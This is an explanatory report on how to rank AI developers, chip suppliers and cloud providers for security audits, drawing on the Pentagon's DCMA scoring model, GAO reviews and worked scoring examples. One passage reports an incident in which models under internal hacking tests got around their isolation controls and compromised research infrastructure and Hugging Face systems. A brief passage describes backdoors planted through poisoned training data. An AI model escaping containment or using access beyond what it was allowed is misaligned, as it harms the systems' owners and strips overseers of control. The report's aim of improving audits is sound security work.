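# Ranking AI developers, chip suppliers and cloud providers for security audits

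## What is being ranked and why

A security audit is an outside check of how well a company protects its systems, staff, sites and products against theft, sabotage and disruption. Governments, customers and insurers have reason to want such audits of the companies behind AI services. Because there are many of these companies and few qualified inspectors, ranking schemes set rules for deciding which companies to audit first, which must wait and which may never be audited. Most schemes rank companies by how much depends on them, how exposed they are to attack, and how quickly they could be restored or replaced.

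American defence gives an idea of how bad the shortage of auditors can get. The Pentagon relies on 200,000 private companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Under a certification programme called CMMC, the Pentagon planned to require outside assessments of many of the contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. By late 2025 the programme had 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the requirement before it took effect, mainly because of the cost to small firms. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists how to increase the number of auditors quickly without lowering quality among the most urgent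 problems to solve.

A ranking also needs a list of candidates, and nobody keeps a good one. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, told the House Intelligence Committee in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that the US government has no systematic way to notice when a company becomes strategically important. He said officials too often find out because the company has won a defence contract or suffered an intrusion.

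### The layers of the AI supply chain

The AI supply chain is the set of companies that supply the models, chips, computing capacity, software and data an AI service needs. Deciding which companies to include is part of the ranking problem. Brackett (2026) warns in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, that a broad definition weakens any attempt to set priorities, while a narrow one leaves out real risks. Developers, chip suppliers and cloud providers get most of the attention, and "provider" here means a company in any of these three layers. Some companies belong to more than one. Google trains models, designs chips and rents out computing capacity, so an audit of one of these businesses reveals little about the other two.

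Much of an auditor's routine is the same for every type of company. According to CSIS, assessors in the Pentagon's programme were to read a company's policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected security measures. Auditors would look for different things at AI developers, chip suppliers and cloud providers.

A developer trains AI models, and its most valuable possession may be the models' weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. An auditor would want to know who can reach the weights, how the company monitors staff with privileged access, and how well it isolates its experiments. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to non-public information and to examine computing hardware and governance as well as software, because a model can do harm before the company releases it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance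 of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident that supports their view. The company was internally testing the hacking ability of models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, along with systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's public products would have had no reason to examine that test environment.

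Chip suppliers include the firms that design AI chips, the factories that make them and the makers of the factories' machines. Brackett singles out TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, as unusually important in a concentrated industry. An auditor at TSMC would ask how the company protects its customers' designs and its own manufacturing knowledge, who could tamper with a chip between design and delivery, and what would happen if one site closed. Feith lists TSMC and the Dutch machine maker ASML as targets for Chinese intelligence, on the reasoning that a country unable to buy a technology will go after the people, processes and designs behind it.

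Cloud providers run the data centres in which developers train and serve their models. The audit covers guards and locks, the separation of one customer's data from another's, administrators' access, and the power supply. On July 22, 2026, a routine transmission fault in Northern Virginia caused about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand to switch from the grid to backup generators, and voltage and frequency swung as far away as Chicago. Operators prevented a blackout, but Feith worries that an adversary with remote access to enough batteries and power controls could cause such a swing on purpose. Auditors are also getting stricter standards for data centres. One draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is for facilities that must plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers.

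How much an audit proves varies too. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for developers. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, made the same complaint about certification, calling compliance "a point in time check". A ranking therefore has to cover how soon auditors return to each company as well as which companies they audit first.

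### Criticality, vulnerability, threat and recovery

Much of the vocabulary of these schemes comes from counter-terrorism. Raymond Decker of GAO explained the terms to a Senate committee in October 2001, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks. His testimony, in *Homeland Security* (Decker, 2001), is still a good place to learn them.

A threat is an actor or hazard that could cause a loss. The Pentagon judged terrorist groups by their capabilities, intentions and past activities. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attack or accident could exploit. Decker gives the example of a car park so close to a military building that a car bomb there would destroy the building. Criticality is how much harm follows if an asset is lost, whatever the chance of losing it. Assessors measure that harm against a mission, a task that must not fail, such as carrying out a military operation or running a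 payment system. Criticality can change by the hour; a stadium, for example, is a more critical target when it is full.

Recovery means restoring or replacing what was lost, and is measured in time and cost. Decker includes it in criticality, listing the ability to rebuild a capability and the cost of repair alongside importance to the mission. Keeping recovery separate helps, since a provider may be important mostly because replacing it would take a long time.

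*Risk Management and Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a report by the US Congress's research service (CRS), describes risk assessment as combining information on threat, vulnerability and consequence. Consequence is close to what Decker calls criticality. GAO explains that the US Coast Guard assesses risk scenario by scenario, which lets it compare very different targets in different ports. Comparing a chip factory with a software company requires a similar method.

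The simplest method is to multiply the chance that someone makes a serious attempt within a year by the chance that the attempt succeeds and by the harm it would cause. Here are two invented providers, with harm in arbitrary units.

| | Alder, a chip supplier | Birch, a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm for each day without it | 0.5 | 2 |
| Days to recover | 180 | 20 |
| Criticality (harm per day × days) | 90 | 40 |
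| Threat (chance of a serious attempt in a year) | 10% | 60% |
| Vulnerability (chance that the attempt succeeds) | 20% | 50% |
| Risk (expected harm in a year) | 1.8 | 12 |

Alder has more than twice Birch's criticality score, but Birch's risk score is almost seven times Alder's because attackers target Birch more often and succeed more often. Faster recovery alone can also change the criticality ranking. If Alder's customers could bring in a second supplier within 60 days, its criticality would fall from 90 to 30, below Birch's, even though its own defences would be no better.

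There is a strong case for auditing companies in order of risk. If an audit led a company to halve its vulnerability, the audit would prevent 6 units of expected harm a year at Birch and 0.9 at Alder.

An audit is meant to discover how vulnerable an organisation is, so before anyone has visited Alder, the 20% estimate of its vulnerability is a guess. It may rest on Alder's own description of itself, and such descriptions have often been wrong. For eight years the Pentagon largely let contractors report their own compliance with its security rules, and when its inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were in violation, according to CSIS. Threat estimates are no more certain. Decker warned that officials can never know they have identified every threat. If Alder's true figures were a 20% chance of an attempt and a 90% chance of success, its risk would be 16.2, and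 it would rank ahead of Birch after all. Attackers also respond to defences, so tightening security at Birch may send some of them to Alder.

Criticality is easier to estimate from outside than risk, because much of it can be judged from contracts, market shares and the time customers need to switch. This is a reason to use criticality to decide which companies are on the list, and rough risk estimates to order them. An oil company that GAO studied did something similar. It sorted possible losses into four grades, from negligible to catastrophic, and ranked highest its most important assets under the attack scenarios it thought most likely. Broad grades like these suit rough estimates better than precise scores do.

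### Three kinds of loss

In the table above, loss means a stoppage, with harm building up each day until the provider recovers. A provider can also suffer a loss while everything keeps running.

One way is theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Feith says he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI information. Theft of model weights would be worse. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda drawn up with more than 20 experts, points out that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that a thief gets the finished model. The thief can then remove its safeguards with a little more training and pass it on. This can't be undone, because nobody can recall the copies. A rival may not need the weights, because it can train its own model on the answers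 of someone else's, a method called distillation. The White House said in April 2026 that foreign entities, principally in China, were doing this to American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

The other way is secret alteration, in which someone tampers with training data, weights or hardware and the product still seems to work. For instance, poisoned training data can give a model a backdoor, so it behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. Secret alteration harms the provider's customers, and the harm can grow until someone notices. The company can't start to recover until then, and it has to work out which earlier versions are clean. Security engineers classify the three kinds of loss as failures of availability, confidentiality and integrity.

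Schemes built around a mission, such as the Pentagon's weighted score for defence contractors, mostly measure stoppages, which makes sense for a bridge or a shell factory. If someone copied Birch's model weights, it would be the worst day in the company's history, but the service would keep running. The days to recover would be zero, and 2 times zero gives a criticality of zero.

Yet people who worry about AI developers mostly worry about theft and tampering. Feith names three threats to the leading laboratories: cyber penetration, insiders and distillation. All three are mainly ways of taking something. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' agenda gave top priority to a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI assets, and two more of their ten most important items are hardware protections for model weights. A ranking scheme could account for this by giving each provider a separate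 harm figure for each kind of loss. Somebody would then have to decide how many days of outage equal one stolen model, because multiplication cannot settle that. Anyone who proposes to make AI an infrastructure sector would have to make the same judgement.

### The missing audit method

A ranking is only as useful as the audits that follow it, and, as Gekker and colleagues point out, AI security has no agreed audit procedures. They write that standards have multiplied, but regulators still lack practical ways to verify that a company follows them, and the field has not settled what to test. They recommend, among other projects, research into whether two assessors examining the same company would reach the same result.

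Their experts ranked audit protocols seventh for importance, up from eighth before the organisers merged two other items about sharing information. Audit protocols came second of all the candidates on cost-effectiveness, which is importance divided by both the effort required and the number of existing projects plus one. These ranks should be treated with caution. Fourteen people attended the scoring workshop, and the experts disagreed about this item more than they did about the average project. The scoring also turned a top mark of 5 into 100 points and a 4 into only 10, so the item's average of 36.83 mostly reflects how many people gave it a 5, probably about a third of them.

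Three of the paper's authors, including the lead author, work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and audits to AI laboratories and governments. They acknowledge in their disclosure statement that audit protocols could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which builds tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND, the research institute that partnered with Irregular on the study, had independent reviewers check the paper and gave them the disclosure. This conflict of interest gives more reason to doubt the rank than the underlying finding, since Brackett also sees no meaningful consensus on how to evaluate trusted AI infrastructure.

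Audits are weakest at detecting the losses that mission-based schemes already miss. Gekker and colleagues give distillation and training-data poisoning as their examples of risks that do not fit existing audit procedures. A government could therefore rank a developer first because of these risks and then send auditors who have no reliable test for either.

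## The Pentagon's scoring model for defence contractors

AI auditors lack an agreed method. In the mid-2000s the Pentagon had a standard way to inspect defence plants, but too few teams to inspect them all. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which oversees contractors' work for the Pentagon, built a scoring model to decide which plants to inspect first. GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* (2007) describes the model and criticises much of how DCMA used it. The Pentagon published every factor and weight, so anyone can try the model on AI providers by hand.

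National Guard teams carried out the inspections. They looked for ways that natural disaster, technical failure, human error, crime or terrorism might stop a plant from working, and checked how much it depended on outside electricity and fuel. Before each visit, DCMA negotiated a written agreement with the owner, who was free to refuse, about what the team would do and how it would protect the company's information.

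### From hundreds of thousands of sites to 203

The defence industry has hundreds of thousands of sites, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Base Critical Infrastructure and Key Resources Sector-Specific Plan* (2007). DCMA thought collecting data on all of them would waste its limited resources, so it had experts shorten the list before scoring began.

The experts called a site important if it met any one of five tests: it was a sole source (the only supplier able to provide an item); it used obsolete, enabling or emerging technology; it took a long time to make its products; it had no way to raise output quickly in a war; or its unit costs had risen steeply. GAO reports that about 900 sites met at least one test.

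To count as critical, an important site had to meet at least one of four stricter tests:

- It was a single source, meaning the only current supplier although the Pentagon could qualify others, and it had a unique technology or capability whose loss could significantly affect military operations.
- It was a prime contractor, one that sells directly to the Pentagon, and its capabilities supported numerous programmes or industries.
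- It was a single-source subcontractor that supported numerous programmes across the armed services, and qualifying a replacement would take a long time.
- It was an essential source of advanced technology.

That left 203 critical sites, 194 in the United States and nine abroad. By June 1, 2007, the teams had finished eight assessments under the new programme, all in the United States, and had three more under way.

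These tests would do little to sort AI providers. Nearly every AI company uses emerging technology, so nearly all would count as important. A leading developer might then count as critical because it is an essential source of advanced technology, even if the Pentagon could buy a comparable model from a rival. The tests suit chip suppliers better, since "single source" and "long time to qualify a replacement" describe real differences between chip suppliers. A cloud provider might never reach the list, because the Pentagon left commercial power, communications and other utilities to other departments, and a cloud service that rents computers to everyone looks a lot like a utility.

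GAO calls the 203 "contractors", but the Pentagon rated individual facilities, because one company may own both critical and unimportant ones. It did not assess networks or whole systems. The Pentagon described the industry as a loose confederation of sites and thought that losing one would have little effect on the others. That is a fair description of forges and shell factories but a poor one of a cloud provider, which may run dozens of data centres with the same software and administrators, so a single mistake can stop several at once.

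### Sixteen factors

DCMA scored each critical site from 1 to 3 on each of 16 factors, with 3 being the most critical. It multiplied each score by the factor's weight and added up the results.

| Factor | Weight | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on multiple programmes | 16 | Mission |
| Impact on current war-fighting capabilities | 15 | Mission |
| Impact on projected war-fighting capabilities | 14 | Mission |
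| Corporate financial risk | 13 | Economic |
| Economic viability of the site | 12 | Economic |
| Recovery plan | 11 | Mission |
| Reconstitution: time | 10 | Mission |
| Reconstitution: cost | 9 | Economic |
| Known external threats to the facility | 8 | Threat |
| Known security issues | 7 | Threat |
| Disaster risk | 6 | Threat |
| Collateral damage from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive material | 5 | Threat |
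| Populated area | 4 | Threat |
| Site's share of local employment | 3 | Economic |
| Follow-up to an awareness visit | 2 | Other |
| Vulnerability assessment completed or scheduled | 1 | Other |

The weights sum to 136, so totals can run from 136, for a site that scores one on every factor, to 408, for a site that scores three on every factor. Mission factors account for 66 of the 136, economic factors for 37, threat factors for 30 and the other two together for 3. Recovery has no category of its own, but the recovery plan and the time and cost of reconstitution (restarting production) together account for 30, or 22% of the total weight.

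The Pentagon called the result a site's "criticality", but in Decker's terms it mixes criticality with threat and vulnerability. Because these are added together, a high mark on one can make up for a low mark on another. A site with the lowest marks on all five mission factors could still collect almost half of the points from the economic and threat factors. Multiplying chance by harm, as in the Alder and Birch example, would give a site whose loss did no harm a risk of zero. DCMA's experts should have already removed any such site from the list, so the extreme case was unlikely, but milder versions could still have moved sites up or down.

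The two lightest factors concern DCMA's own dealings with the site. One is follow-up to an awareness visit, which is a briefing for the site's managers, and the other is whether the site has had a vulnerability assessment or has one booked. A completed assessment hardly changes a site's rank because its weight is only 1 out of 136. If DCMA had scheduled visits by score alone, its teams would have returned to the same plants year after year, so someone had to keep track of completed visits separately.

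### What a weight of 16 means

DCMA's weights run from 16 to 1 without a gap or a tie, as they would if someone had simply ranked sixteen factors by importance and numbered them from the bottom. The Pentagon says the weights reflect the effect of a loss on its mission, along with present and future economic considerations. They may well do so, but only as a ranking. They show that DCMA cared more about current war-fighting than about projected war-fighting, but not how much more.

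The arithmetic still treats the ranks as amounts. An effect on multiple programmes counts twice as much as a known external threat and 16 times as much as a completed assessment. If DCMA had added a seventeenth factor at the bottom of the list, the top factor would have counted 17 times as much as the last one, even though nobody had changed their mind about how important the top factor was.

Decision analysts have several formulas for turning a rank order into weights, and the order alone doesn't determine which one DCMA should use. DCMA's weights match a formula called rank sum. Another, rank reciprocal, sets the weights in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which would give the top factor about 30% of the total instead of 12%. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (Burk and Nehring, 2023) tested eight such formulas against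 a large sample of weights that people had given in real decisions.

The weight given to a factor should also depend on how much the sites differ on it. If the quickest plant on the list needs four weeks to restart and the slowest needs five, restart time should get little weight, even if it is vital in general, because it barely separates the plants. It should get a lot of weight if the times range from one week to five years.

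Splitting a subject into several factors also raises its weight. Recovery gets 22% partly because DCMA split it into three factors. If DCMA had merged them into one factor, ranked where the recovery plan is now, the list would have had 14 factors and recovery's weight would have been 9 out of 105, or under 9%. Anyone who designs a scheme for AI providers can raise or lower the importance of recovery this way without meaning to.

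### What GAO found

DCMA chose the weights and much of the model's input data by subjective judgement, with little review. The official who built the model in September 2004 told GAO that the exact weights were its most controversial part. He was also the only person who fully understood the model, and he was responsible for scoring every site. DCMA planned to write guidance for other users but had not set a date.

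Some subjectivity is unavoidable, since no measurement can settle how much weight to give a weak balance sheet relative to a nearby fault line. A more serious defect was that one person designed the model and assigned the scores alone, so nobody else could check whether two similar plants had received similar scores, or explain the ranking if he changed jobs.

GAO also objected to how DCMA handled missing data. When DCMA had no information about a factor, it gave the site the high-risk mark as a precaution. In the finished ranking, a plant that had disclosed serious problems could therefore look the same as one that had disclosed nothing, even though the first needs repairs and more information is needed about the second.

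A lot of data was missing. In 2004 DCMA sent contractors a questionnaire with a covering letter from an assistant secretary of defense, and had its staff at the plants encourage replies. Some of the forms came back incomplete or unreliable. In 2005 DCMA sent a revised version without the help of those staff, and only 30% of the contractors responded. It sent none in 2006. Contractors were especially reluctant to discuss their finances, disaster planning, reconstitution and forecasts. The two financial factors near the top of the table and the three recovery factors together carry 55 of the 136 points, or 40% of the score. DCMA had some data from its own analysts and from commercial and government sources, so a contractor that didn't reply did not automatically get the top mark on all five factors.

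The threat data were also thin. A Pentagon counterintelligence office supplied some, but under informal arrangements, and DCMA did not routinely get full information from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Counterterrorism Center. GAO concluded that DCMA could not rely on the model's results until this changed, which seems too strong given the weights. Only two factors, external threats and known security issues, depend much on intelligence, and together they carry 15 points. Analysts can judge disaster risk, nearby population and dangerous materials largely from maps and site records. The gaps in business data could distort the ranking far more.

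The most damaging finding was that DCMA did not use the ranking to schedule its visits. Its list of critical sites was secret, and about 52% of the facilities on it had no security clearance, either for the site or for anyone who worked there. DCMA could not tell those companies that they were on the list or discuss their weaknesses with them, so officials started with the cleared sites and then approached the owners they thought most likely to agree. Owners worried that their business secrets would leak, and that they would have to pay for repairs or face liability once an inspector had recorded a weakness. Choosing sites by the owner's willingness probably sends inspectors to the better-run plants, which need inspection less.

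DCMA had tried to get more power. It drafted a law to exempt its assessments from freedom-of-information requests, and contract terms to let the government inspect critical plants. Pentagon officials left the draft law out of the proposals they sent to Congress, and the contract terms never reached the council that writes defence procurement rules.

The Air Force gave no input for the 2006 version of the list, and contractors on the most secret programmes may have been missing from it. None of the nine foreign sites had been assessed. DCMA planned a trial visit to one in 2006 but cancelled it because the agency had no procedure for inspecting suppliers abroad. Anyone ranking AI chip suppliers for audits would face the same problem immediately, because TSMC is based in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands.

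Progress was also slow. In November 2006 DCMA planned 19 assessments for the next year, 50 a year through 2010 and 20 a year after that. By May 2007 it had cut the first year's number to 14 and planned 21 in each of the next two years, reaching 50 a year only from 2010. Under both plans, the first round would last until 2012. DCMA then meant to reassess all 203 sites every three years, which would take about 68 visits a year, more than the 50 it planned for its busiest years.

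### The Pentagon's replies

The Pentagon partly agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations. On the model's quality, it said that DCMA had coordinated a review with the Pentagon's modelling office and Canada's defence department, and that outsiders had commented favourably on the model's structure. GAO replied that DCMA had not yet arranged those reviews when GAO did its work, and that the outsiders' comments were informal and undocumented.

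The Pentagon conceded that a better plan might improve the response to its questionnaires, but said it could not force anyone to answer. GAO noted that responses had fallen when DCMA stopped coordinating the effort. To close the gaps in the critical list, the Pentagon promised a formal process linking sites to military tasks. On foreign suppliers, it said about 95% of the listed sites were in the continental United States and it would work with the State Department on the rest.

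The most persuasive part of the reply was its defence of the visiting schedule. A team might save time by visiting several plants in one area, and a visit could not be allowed to disrupt production. If an owner refused, DCMA should move on to the next site while it kept negotiating, and in some cases it could accept a company's own assessment if that met the required standards. GAO did not object to visits out of order, as long as DCMA recorded the reasons. Without that record, nobody can tell whether DCMA had a good reason to change the order or habitually visits whichever companies agree.

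GAO later closed all four recommendations as implemented, mostly because the Pentagon had issued a strategy in March 2008 and an instruction that April. As evidence on the outside technical review, GAO cited DCMA's statement that it was open to one. So "implemented" meant that the Pentagon had adopted suitable rules and plans, even if nobody had checked whether the scores were better.

### Scoring three AI providers

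The example below applies DCMA's weights to three invented companies. It marks them on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0, 0.5 and 1 correspond to the Pentagon's 1, 2 and 3. Both the scale and the marks are assumptions made for the sake of the arithmetic.

| Factor | Weight | Developer | Chip supplier | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple programmes | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Current war-fighting | 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
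| Projected war-fighting | 14 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Corporate financial risk | 13 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Site viability | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery plan | 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reconstitution: time | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reconstitution: cost | 9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| External threats | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Security issues | 7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Disaster risk | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Collateral damage | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
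| Populated area | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Local employment | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Awareness follow-up | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assessment completed or scheduled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 136** | | **70.5** | **79.5** | **55** |

The chip supplier ranks first with 79.5, followed by the developer with 70.5 and the cloud provider with 55. The Pentagon's own scale would give the same order, with totals of 295, 277 and 246. The chip supplier's factory would be slow and expensive to rebuild, and it is in a disaster-prone region. The developer has weaker finances and more security problems. The cloud provider matters most to current operations, but it has a good recovery plan and its location poses no threat.

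Now suppose the developer refuses to disclose its corporate finances, its recovery plan, the time reconstitution would take, or its cost. Under DCMA's rule, each of these four marks rises from 0.5 to 1, which adds 21.5 points. The developer then scores 92 and moves into first place, even though only its willingness to answer has changed.

This result has some merit, because auditors learn more from visiting a company they know little about, and a company that expects to be inspected if it doesn't answer has a reason to answer. The incentive could not work for DCMA, because the list was secret and a company could refuse the visit as easily as the questionnaire. It would work better for AI providers if a regulator published the rule and had the power to inspect.

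Even then, showing the uncertainty would be better than hiding it in a single number. If the four missing marks could be anything from 0 to 1, the developer's score lies somewhere between 49 and 92. At the bottom of that range it would come last, behind the cloud provider, and at the top it would come first. With a range that wide, an auditor would need more information before trusting the ranking. GAO advised DCMA to start with the missing data that carry the most weight, which here means the developer's finances. These make up 13 of the 43 points in doubt, and an auditor might be able to score them by asking for the accounts, without a site visit.

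The second change starts again from the original marks and removes the six factors that describe a particular place: the site's economic viability, external threats to the facility, disaster risk, collateral damage, nearby population and local employment. These may matter little for a developer that can run its models in another data centre, a possibility that a later section examines. Without these factors, the maximum score is 98 points. The developer gets 62.5 (63.8%), the chip supplier 62 (63.3%) and the cloud provider 51 (52.0%).

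The developer now leads by half a point, which is too little to be meaningful, since a slightly worse security mark would put the chip supplier back in front. Dropping the six factors is also unfair to the chip supplier, whose factory cannot move out of an earthquake zone. A better scheme would keep the site factors for companies that are tied to their sites and replace them for the others, but it would then need a way to compare scores based on different factors.

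The choice of weights can matter as much as the choice of factors. The next table keeps the original marks and DCMA's order of importance, and changes only how steeply the weights fall.

| How the weights fall | Developer | Chip supplier | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 15, 14 and so on, as in DCMA's model | 51.8% | 58.5% | 40.4% |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on | 62.4% | 65.4% | 56.4% |
| Almost everything on the top four factors, nearly equally | 75% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
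| Almost everything on the top two factors, nearly equally | 75% | 75% | 100% |

The chip supplier stays first under both standard formulas, though its lead shrinks from 6.6 percentage points to 3. The developer would come first if only the top four factors mattered much, and the cloud provider would come first if almost all the weight went to the number of programmes and current war-fighting. All of these weightings are consistent with DCMA's order of importance, and the model provides no way to settle how much weight each factor should get.

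The example also illustrates how little theft counts in the scoring. If spies copied the developer's model weights, DCMA's analyst could raise its marks for external threats and security issues to the maximum. That would add 7.5 points, for a total of 78, and the developer would still rank below the chip supplier. No other factor concerns the loss of something that can be copied.

### When companies share a weakness

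A ranked list would still have some faults even with better marks and weights. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, compared two common ways to spend a limited safety budget. One is to choose the set of projects that together reduce risk the most. The other is to rank the projects and fund them in order until the money runs out. Cox showed that the two methods conflict when the benefits of different projects are uncertain but correlated.

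AI providers often share suppliers and software, so the point applies to them. For example, two cloud providers might run the same management software, with the same undiscovered flaw. An audit of either would find the flaw, and the software's maker would then fix it for both, preventing 10 units of harm at one provider and 9 at the other. An audit of an unrelated chip supplier would prevent 6. An auditor who has time for two audits and follows the ranking would choose both cloud providers and prevent 19 units, because the second audit would find nothing new. Auditing one cloud provider and the chip supplier would prevent 25.

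DCMA's model could not take this into account, since it scored each site separately. An auditor can do so by checking what the companies at the top of the list have in common before booking any visits. This requires data about suppliers' suppliers, which is harder to get than data about a company's own finances.

*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) objects to rough grades as such, arguing that qualitative rankings can be inconsistent with a proper calculation of risk. It recommends simple models that use real quantities throughout, with managers reviewing the results. Although the marks in DCMA's model are numbers, 1, 2 and 3 are only grades of low, medium and high. Replacing "3" with "18 months to restart" would make the score easier to check. The advice is harder to follow for threats, because DCMA barely had enough intelligence to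 give a grade. A probability based on the same intelligence would be no more reliable, though stating it as a range would at least show how little DCMA knew.

### Later versions

Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre, carried out an outside review of the model and recommended changes, which DCMA adopted, according to the Department of Defense (2010). Version 3.0 had five main factors, divided into 24 smaller ones, with marks from 1 to 5. Mission counted for 35% of the score, threat and vulnerability for 25%, the company's finances and ownership for 20%, the local economy for 10%, and recovery for 10%, less than half its share in 2007.

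These percentages at least look like judgements of how much each factor matters, since they include a tie and some unequal gaps. But the new version would suit AI providers worse than the old one. The time needed to restore production counts for 3% of the total, down from about 7%, even though a long restoration time may be the main reason to put a chip supplier near the top of a list. Factors related to a site's surroundings (nearby population, disasters, dangerous materials and local jobs) count for roughly 30% in version 3.0, up from 13% in 2007.

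All four mission sub-factors counted the military programmes that used the site, either in total or within various high-priority groups. Counting programmes is more objective than asking one expert for a score, but it could easily miss an AI developer whose model reaches soldiers through a general office-software subscription, because no programme manager would list the developer as a supplier.

The same plan called cyber attack the most serious threat to the defence industry, yet none of the 24 sub-factors covers it. DCMA intended to work on adding it the following year. Inspections had continued slowly, and teams had completed 52 site assessments by the end of the 2009 financial year. The Pentagon now expected to do 25 to 30 a year, about half the rate it had planned in 2007 for 2010 onwards.

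The Pentagon later turned to a method that scores each supplier on fragility, the likelihood that a disruption will hit it, and criticality, how hard it would be to replace. An analyst plots suppliers on a grid and looks for those that score high on both. Because the two scores are not added together, weak finances cannot make an unimportant company look vital.

Missing data remains a problem for the method. *Supply Chain Risk Management for Army Air to Ground Missile Acquisition Programs* (Hudgins, 2025) applies it to companies behind two American missiles, the Hellfire and its successor. The large prime contractors were critical but fairly stable, and earned over 60% of their revenue from the Pentagon. The most worrying suppliers were specialised firms further down the chain, which depended on global markets for parts such as electronics and had few substitutes. Information about them was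 so scarce that Hudgins often had to rely on qualitative judgement.

These specialised firms also earned very little from defence, so they had little reason to fill in a Pentagon questionnaire. Many AI providers are in the same position, because most of their customers are civilian. Hudgins notes that in 2014 the Obama administration went further and invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry, to press companies for supply-chain data. The resulting assessment exposed major weaknesses, but it took so much work that the Pentagon struggled to keep it up to date. DCMA still ranks defence sites, but its current manual, *Defense Industrial Base Critical Asset Identification and Prioritization* (2018, last amended in November 2025), uses a series of tests instead of a weighted score.

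## How defence contractors are tiered and inspected today

Two Pentagon agencies now rank defence suppliers separately. DCMA identifies the suppliers whose loss would most harm the armed forces, using the series of tests that replaced its 16-factor score. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) inspects companies that hold classified contracts, and uses its own method to choose which to visit first. An AI provider could rank high with one agency even if it is unknown to the other.

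### DCMA's four lists

Under its manual, as amended in November 2025, DCMA starts with products. Its staff nominate products that they come across while overseeing contracts, and analysts decide which belong on the "important capabilities list". A product qualifies only if its sources are limited. It must come from a sole source, a single source, or a group of suppliers of which the Pentagon needs more than one, perhaps because none has enough capacity alone. It must also meet at least one of four criteria:

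- Three or more programmes use it.
- It represents an obsolete, enabling or emerging technology.
- It takes 12 months or more to make.
- The production line limits how far output could rise in an emergency.

In 2007 emerging technology was enough on its own. Now it helps only if the product's sources are limited too.

DCMA then turns from products to facilities. It looks at all the listed products that a facility makes and asks whether the facility meets any one of three criteria for a "task asset":

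- It is a sole or single source with a capability unique to defence, no reliable alternative exists, and replacing it would take too long or cost too much for the Pentagon's acquisition plans.
- It has, or is developing, a unique technology essential to keeping the US military technologically superior.
- It is neither a sole nor a single source, but it has a capability essential to defence, and exceptional circumstances make its survival necessary for current operations or acquisition plans.

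A plant that makes five listed parts therefore gets one entry, and analysts judge its capabilities together. This works well for a forge. An AI model is also a product, but it is harder to decide which of its developer's buildings belong on the list.

The next list is for "task critical assets". The military could lose a task asset without severe damage to a mission, but losing a task critical asset would make a mission fail or severely degrade it. Under DoD's *Mission Assurance Construct* (2018), the Pentagon-wide rules that DCMA follows, an asset can qualify in four ways:

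- Nothing else can do the job.
- Several similar assets have to work together, and losing any one would cripple the system. If the military needs four locomotives to move enough cargo, the four count as one asset.
- A substitute exists, but using it would cripple another part of the same mission.
- A workaround exists, but nobody has tested or certified it.

These assets have their own tiers. Losing a Tier 1 asset would cause a strategic mission to fail, and losing a Tier 2 asset would degrade one. Tier 3 assets belong to forces that currently have no strategic mission, and would move to a higher tier if those forces were given one. DCMA nominates companies using its own classified procedures, so outsiders can't check its choices.

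"Defense critical assets" rank highest, because losing one could cause several strategic missions to fail or be severely degraded at once. The Secretary of Defense approves this list, and the Pentagon tries to keep it as short as possible by building alternatives. For every task critical asset in the top two tiers, the officials responsible for the mission must record what would justify downgrading or removing it, such as a second communications route in a different place. A list of AI providers could usefully copy this rule, so that everyone knows what would make a provider less critical.

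The Pentagon still uses these tiers. The U.S. Air Force's March 2026 instruction, *AFI10-2400* (2026), organises the service's protection work around defense critical assets and the top two tiers of task critical assets.

### Why a series of tests gives different results from a score

Under the old score, weak finances could offset a facility's low marks on military missions. Now a facility that fails the mission test is dropped from consideration, regardless of its finances.

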